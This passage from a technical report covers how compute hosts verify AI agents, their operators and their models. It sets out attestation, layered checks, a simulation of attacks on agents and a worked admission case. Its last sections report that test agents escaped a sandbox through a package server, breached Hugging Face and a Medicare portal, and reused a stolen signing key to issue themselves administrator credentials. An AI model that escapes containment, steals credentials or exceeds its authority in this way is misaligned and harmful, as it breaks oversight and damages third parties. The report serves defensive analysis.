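| Mistral 3B | 0.75 s | 0.76 s | 1.33 s | 5.94 s |
| Mistral 8B | 0.90 s | 1.06 s | 1.59 s | 6.03 s |

Later calls take longer because the agent sends the whole conversation again each time. The paper describes the slowdown as typically less than threefold, but by the 32nd call it was more than threefold for four of the five models. Larch could reduce the slowdown by having the agent summarise older messages. A few extra seconds would hardly matter for an order of 256 chips, but they would matter for an agent that makes thousands of quick decisions.

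The researchers also built a trading agent that uses TEE relays for public market data and Web Proofs for its calls to Claude Haiku 4.5. Each decision took 5.8 seconds on average, compared with 4.2 seconds when the model calls also went through a TEE relay.

Like Binding Agent ID, a Web Proof doesn't cover the model's own computation. It depends on the provider running the model it advertises and on the notary being honest. If the notary conspired with Larch or lost control of its signing key, Larch could present an invented conversation as real. Running the notary in a TEE makes this harder, but the host then depends on a chip maker again. The TEE also added about 12% to the time for 32 calls.

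VET also can't stop Larch from choosing among genuine answers. If Alder-70B recommended a certain order in 5% of its answers, Larch could ask 60 times and have a 95% chance of getting that recommendation at least once. It could then submit that answer with a valid proof. Grigor and colleagues acknowledge this problem and also acknowledge that their system can't tell an old proof from a new one. The host could prevent the reuse of old proofs by requiring a nonce in the prompt, but Larch could still ask the same question 60 times with that nonce.

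A zero-knowledge proof could in principle cover the model's own computation. But in Grigor and colleagues' comparison, proving one output of a network with 61,000 weights took about 15 seconds. Alder-70B has more than a million times as many weights, so if the time grew in proportion, proving a single token would take about 199 days. Larger models need a faster method, and VET accepts attestation as the proof for a model that Larch runs itself. Attestation slows the model by up to 30%, according to Grigor and colleagues. If Larch also owns the machine, it can attack the chip that signs the attestation report.

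## Combining the checks and tracing an operator afterwards

No single check covers all four claims procurement-7 makes, so a host has to combine several. In the table, "settles" means a pass is usually enough to act on, or the check stops the adversary. "Supports" means the host also needs other evidence, and a dash means the check makes little or no difference.

| Claim or adversary | Identity documents | Ownership and list searches | Signed request or workload identity | Delegation token | Digests of the weights | Tests of the answers | Attestation |
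|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim: operator identity | Supports | Supports | Supports | – | – | – | – |
| Claim: operator status | – | Supports | – | – | – | – | – |
| Claim: agent and user | – | – | Supports | Settles | – | – | Supports |
| Claim: model | – | – | – | – | Settles | Supports | Settles |
| Adversary: restricted company behind an intermediary | – | Supports | – | Supports | – | – | – |
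| Adversary: invented identity | Supports | Supports | – | – | – | – | – |
| Adversary: thief of valid credentials | – | Supports | Supports | Supports | – | – | Supports |
| Adversary: operator that mislabels its model | – | – | – | – | Settles | Supports | Settles |
| Adversary: agent that exceeds its authority | – | – | – | Supports | – | – | Supports |

Each check said to settle a question does so only under certain conditions. For delegation tokens, the host must know that the token comes from the user's own server. For digests, the host must load the weights itself, and for attestation, the machine must be somewhere Larch Analytics can't tamper with it.

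To verify the operator's identity, the provider must check documents for Larch and Dana Lim, as well as a signature from the key Lim registered when she opened the account.

Nothing in the table settles operator status, and only ownership and list searches bear on it at all.

### Checks that fail for the same reason

Suppose a host uses two checks to find restricted companies, and each misses 10% of them. If the checks fail for unrelated reasons, only 1% get past both (10% × 10%).

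But suppose that 1,000 restricted companies apply, and that 90 of them pass both checks by using a front company with clean papers. Each check also misses ten of the other 910, for unrelated reasons.

| Checks in use | Restricted companies missed, of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| One check | 100 |
| Two checks, if all their failures were unrelated | 10 |
| Two checks that the 90 front companies defeat | About 90 |
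| Three checks that the 90 front companies defeat | About 90 |
| The same two, plus a check that catches only half of the front companies | About 45 |

A mediocre check of something different is therefore worth more here than a third good check of the same kind. A front company's director can supply a register extract, an ownership chart and a letter, so the three documents are not independent evidence. Payment and login records come from another source, so they may reveal what the director has hidden. Hardware checks can share a weakness too. The TEE.fail attack on Intel's processors also defeated the check on Nvidia's chips.

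The host can measure how often the two checks miss the same companies by putting invented front companies through both. If each check misses 20 out of 200 and the misses are unrelated, about two companies would get past both. If 16 get past both, the checks share a weakness.

After its own agents breached Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI recommended overlapping, independent controls in its technical report on the breach. The agents' test environment had no direct internet access, but the agents could reach a shared server that supplied software packages, and they escaped the environment through flaws in that server.

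Extra checks also produce extra false alarms. If seven unrelated checks each wrongly flag 5% of honest customers, about 30% of them will fail at least one (1 − 0.95⁷). A failed check should therefore usually lead to a question rather than an automatic refusal.

### The Agent Trust Infrastructure simulation

Nguyen and Husain measured how much each check adds in Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI), their system for agents that work across organisations. They simulated eight organisations, each with five agents that handle university work such as admissions and financial aid, and used two of the organisations for the attacks.

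The 14 attacks included an outsider without credentials, a forged certificate, a replayed transaction, a swapped model, hidden instructions in a document, and two offices that pool private data. For each attack, the researchers planned 75 trials, with five wordings each tested three times on five AI models. A panel of five models judged whether each attempt had failed. The researchers then added ATI's layers one at a time.

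| Newest layer | What it does | Average share of attacks stopped | Example of an attack it targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Leaves the agent's model to refuse | 43% | – |
| Identity | Requires a signature from the agent's key | 49% | Outsider without credentials: from 20% to 100% |
| Trust | Checks the certificate and who issued it | 61% | Forged certificate: from 56% to 100% |
| Attestation | Compares the model, tools and instructions with approved versions | 76% | Altered instructions: from 27% to 100% |
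| Policy | Applies fixed rules whenever an agent reads or writes a record | 84% | Replayed transaction: from 15% to 75% |

A fifth layer keeps a signed log and blocks nothing.

The layers complement one another because they fail for different reasons. A forged certificate can come with a working key, which satisfies the identity layer, but the trust layer rejects its issuer. For three attacks that no blocking layer targets, the average share stopped rose much less, from 42% to 50%, and the researchers treat swings of 10 to 25 points in such cases as noise. One of these attacks, the pooling of private data, looks exactly like legitimate work across two offices, so ATI can only flag it for review.

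The checks interfered little with normal work. Agents completed 91% of ordinary tasks without ATI and 92% with it, and the checks took about 174 microseconds per request.

A simulation by a system's own designers can show that its checks work as intended and stop different attacks, but not that a host would stop 84% of real attacks, because the designers chose the attacks and gave each the same weight. ATI stopped hidden instructions only 52% of the time. If half of all real attacks used them, and the rest were split equally among the other 13 types, ATI would stop about 69% of attacks overall.

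The choice of attackers also somewhat favored the system. None of them studied the checks and tried again, hid a restricted company behind a front, or stole a valid private key, a theft ATI can't detect on its own.

For three attacks, the researchers measured only the starting point and the layer that stops the attack, and inferred the other figures. On the 11 attacks they measured fully, the average rose from 40% to 80%. Four of the five judges were also among the models tested, so some models judged their own conduct. The judges agreed on 96% of votes, however.

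### One admission decision from start to finish

Suppose that on 1 December procurement-7 orders 1,000 H100s for 60 days at an American host's data centre in Norway. The chips are for Tern Imaging, an invented Danish company that wants to train a model on medical scans. Tern's parent is a holding company in Luxembourg. The order totals 15.8 million TPP, which is over the US limit if Tern is restricted.

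The host requests the following evidence:

| Question | Evidence requested | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Did Larch's agent place the order? | A signature from the key that Lim registered | Valid |
| Did Tern approve it? | A delegation token from Tern's own server | Valid for 1,000 chips and 60 days |
| Does Tern exist, and who can sign for it? | Its register entry and a director's letter, which the host confirms by telephone | In order |
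| Who owns Tern? | An ownership chart up to the ultimate parent, signed by a director | A German family owns the Luxembourg company |
| Is anyone on a restricted-party list? | The names of all owners and directors | No matches |

The host doesn't ask which model procurement-7 runs on, because the answer wouldn't change this decision.

A commercial ownership database contradicts the chart. It lists a group headquartered in Shenzhen as the owner of 60% of the Luxembourg company since September. The chart may be false or out of date, or the database may have confused two companies with similar names. The host also screens the Shenzhen group and finds no match.

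| Decision | When it would be right |
|---|---|
| Admit all 1,000 chips | Tern proves that the German family still owns its parent |
| Limit the order | A smaller number would be lawful whoever owns Tern |
| Hold the order | Tern can probably obtain a document that resolves the conflict |
| Refuse the order | Tern won't answer, its papers are forgeries, or US sanctions block one of its majority owners |

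The host already provides 300 H100s to restricted companies at this site. The cautious reading of the rule counts all restricted customers together, so the host can provide 457 more before it exceeds the limit of 757. It therefore approves 400 of the 1,000 chips and holds the other 600 for ten working days. If it had found signs of forgery, it would have held all 1,000, because it could no longer have relied on Tern's other papers.

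The host then records its reason in enough detail for somebody else to check it:

> The ultimate parent is unconfirmed. A chart signed on 3 June names German owners, but a database entry dated 14 September lists a Shenzhen group as owning 60%. With 400 chips, the site is under the limit whichever record is correct. A review is due by 15 December.

The record also names the employee who decided and includes copies of the documents they saw. If the entry read only "failed compliance check", Tern would have no specific finding to answer.

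The host tells both Tern and Larch directly what is in doubt and which document would resolve it, in this case the Luxembourg company's current shareholder register. Tern can appeal to a reviewer who took no part in the decision and must reply within five working days. The host needn't explain how it detects linked accounts, since other customers could use that information to avoid detection. The reviewer can correct a mistake about ownership but can't waive the export rule. Only the US Bureau of Industry and Security can license what the rule otherwise forbids.

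On 7 December, Tern sends the register, which shows that the Shenzhen group did buy 60% in September. The chart was therefore correct when the director signed it in June but is now out of date. The host treats Tern as restricted, leaves it with 400 chips and applies for a licence for the other 600.

### When to check again

The decision about Tern holds only while the facts behind it stay the same. A host can't practically repeat every check after every change, so it should decide in advance which findings each kind of event affects.

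| Event | How the host may learn of it | What it should check again |
|---|---|---|
| New owner or parent | Notice from the customer, a register alert, a new payer | Ownership, restricted-party lists and the site's TPP total |
| New model | A changed digest, or answers that fail a test | The model's origin, and any approval that relied on the old model's safeguards |
| New software image | A digest that matches no reference value | The program and what it has permission to do |
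| New use or end user | A delegation token with a new name, or an unusual order | The new user's identity and owners, and any exemption that depended on the old use |
| Leaked key | A report from the customer, a chip maker or another host | Every credential that somebody could have signed with the key |

A new software image doesn't require Lim to show her passport again. But if Larch replaces Alder-70B with a model that is good at breaking into computers, the host may need to look again at who is using the service, because it has become more sensitive.

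Some changes produce no alert, so each finding also needs an expiry time. A host might accept an attestation result for an hour and an ownership chart for six months. When a finding expires, the host should hold new orders until it has checked again. It can usually let a running job continue during the check, unless the law forbids that.

### Withdrawing access from one user

Suppose procurement-7 serves 40 clients, and one of them turns out to be a front for a restricted company that the host may not serve. If the host blocks Larch's key, the other 39 lose access too. It can avoid this if it has given each client a separate account and required a separate delegation token for each:

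1. It rejects the client's existing tokens and any new ones from the same issuer.
2. It stops the client's machines, after saving whatever evidence it may lawfully keep.
3. It replaces any passwords or keys that the client could have copied.
4. It tells Larch which client it has blocked, so that Larch doesn't move the work to another account.
5. It blocks Larch's key only if Larch keeps sending the client's orders or can't tell its clients apart.

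ATI lets each organisation revoke a single agent, but Nguyen and Husain tested only the revocation of a whole partner organisation. Even revoking one agent would be too broad here, because all 40 clients use the same agent.

Deleting an intruder's old accounts doesn't keep it out if it can still sign new credentials, so providers also need to replace the signing keys, as OpenAI's experience in July illustrates. After agents had taken control of its package server, OpenAI revoked their credentials and brought a rebuilt server online on 6 July. By 8 July, agents had found another way to reach the internet. On 19 July, agents in a separate test recovered a signing key that earlier agents had stolen and left in storage. They used it to issue themselves new administrator credentials.

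### Tracing the agents that breached Hugging Face

A host may discover an intrusion without knowing who is responsible, or may not notice it at all. Both happened in the summer of 2026, and OpenAI was the operator in both cases.

| | Hugging Face | Australian Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access | 11–13 July | 19 June, Australian time |
| Host learned of it | Between 13 and 16 July | 11 September |
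| Host learned who was responsible | 20 July | 11 September, from the same email |
| Time from first access to identification | 9 days | 84 days |

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some of their safeguards switched off. The models reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Both companies believe the models were looking for solutions to the test.

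Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, says the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week". The last recovered action in the company's later timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), is from the afternoon of Monday 13 July. Hugging Face had recorded more than 17,000 events and reported the case to law enforcement, but it didn't know whose agents were responsible or which model they used.

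Several pieces of identity evidence existed, and some pointed to the wrong people:

- User credentials. The agents had found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset. Login records for those credentials would have led to their owners, who were not involved.
- The source of the attack. The agents worked through an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the public. An address there would have led to Modal and its customer. But Hugging Face also recovered some of the agents' logs from that application and used them to reconstruct the attack.
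- A server name. Hugging Face's investigation turned up the name of OpenAI's package server, which pointed to the real operator.
- OpenAI's own records. Until early July, many of its test programs had used one shared credential for the package server, so the credential couldn't show which agent was acting.

The two companies were in contact before either knew of the connection. According to its report, OpenAI approached Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates the contact to 16 July, based on a talk by OpenAI. OpenAI began investigating after an alert about its own systems on 19 July. The next day it found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company, and asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials.

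Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. It also told OpenAI that the server name and the same storage account had appeared in its own investigation. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

Requiring agents to sign their requests would probably not have made this faster. The agents had already bypassed OpenAI's controls and were using other people's credentials, so they were unlikely to attach OpenAI's signature.

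The companies might have made the connection up to three days earlier if they had compared evidence on 17 July. OpenAI's report doesn't give the date when Hugging Face discovered the server name, so Hugging Face may or may not have known it by then. Even with only a list of stolen credentials, OpenAI could have searched its own files for them.

Acting on earlier alerts could have prevented the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. On 27 June, its staff traced suspicious network activity to the same kind of test, but the on-call team advised that the test could continue. OpenAI judges, with hindsight, that its new system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

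### Tracing the access to the Medicare portal

In June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then broke into a portal with statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in parliament, dates this to between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) gives 18 June, which was still the date in the United States.

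Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, didn't notice the incident. OpenAI had documented it by 12 August, 54 days later, during a review of past tests and training runs. It emailed Services Australia 29 days after that, on 10 September, at an address for security tips from the public. Staff found the message about 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening.

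The agent had not used an account or password, so there was no login to trace. Services Australia had logs, and on 18 September it was still reviewing them to see whether the agent had done more than OpenAI had reported. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

Better identity evidence would not have shortened the delay much. If the agent had signed its requests, the portal could have recorded OpenAI's name on the first day, but nobody was looking for an intruder. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary inquiry that the breach might have gone undiscovered without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would examine why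 government systems had missed the breach.

Earlier notice would have saved up to 29 days, and a call to the agency's security team could have saved another day and a half. Kwon said that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that it would now notify those affected immediately, even with partial information. The Australian government is considering whether to make such reports mandatory.

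Notification still depends on the operator finding the incident in its own records, which can be slow and expensive. Information Age reports that OpenAI is spending more than US$500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for similar cases, and that it has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide.

Signed requests would have been more useful once the email had arrived. Services Australia could have searched its logs for everything signed with OpenAI's key and compared the results with OpenAI's account. The search would still have missed any requests the agent sent without a signature.
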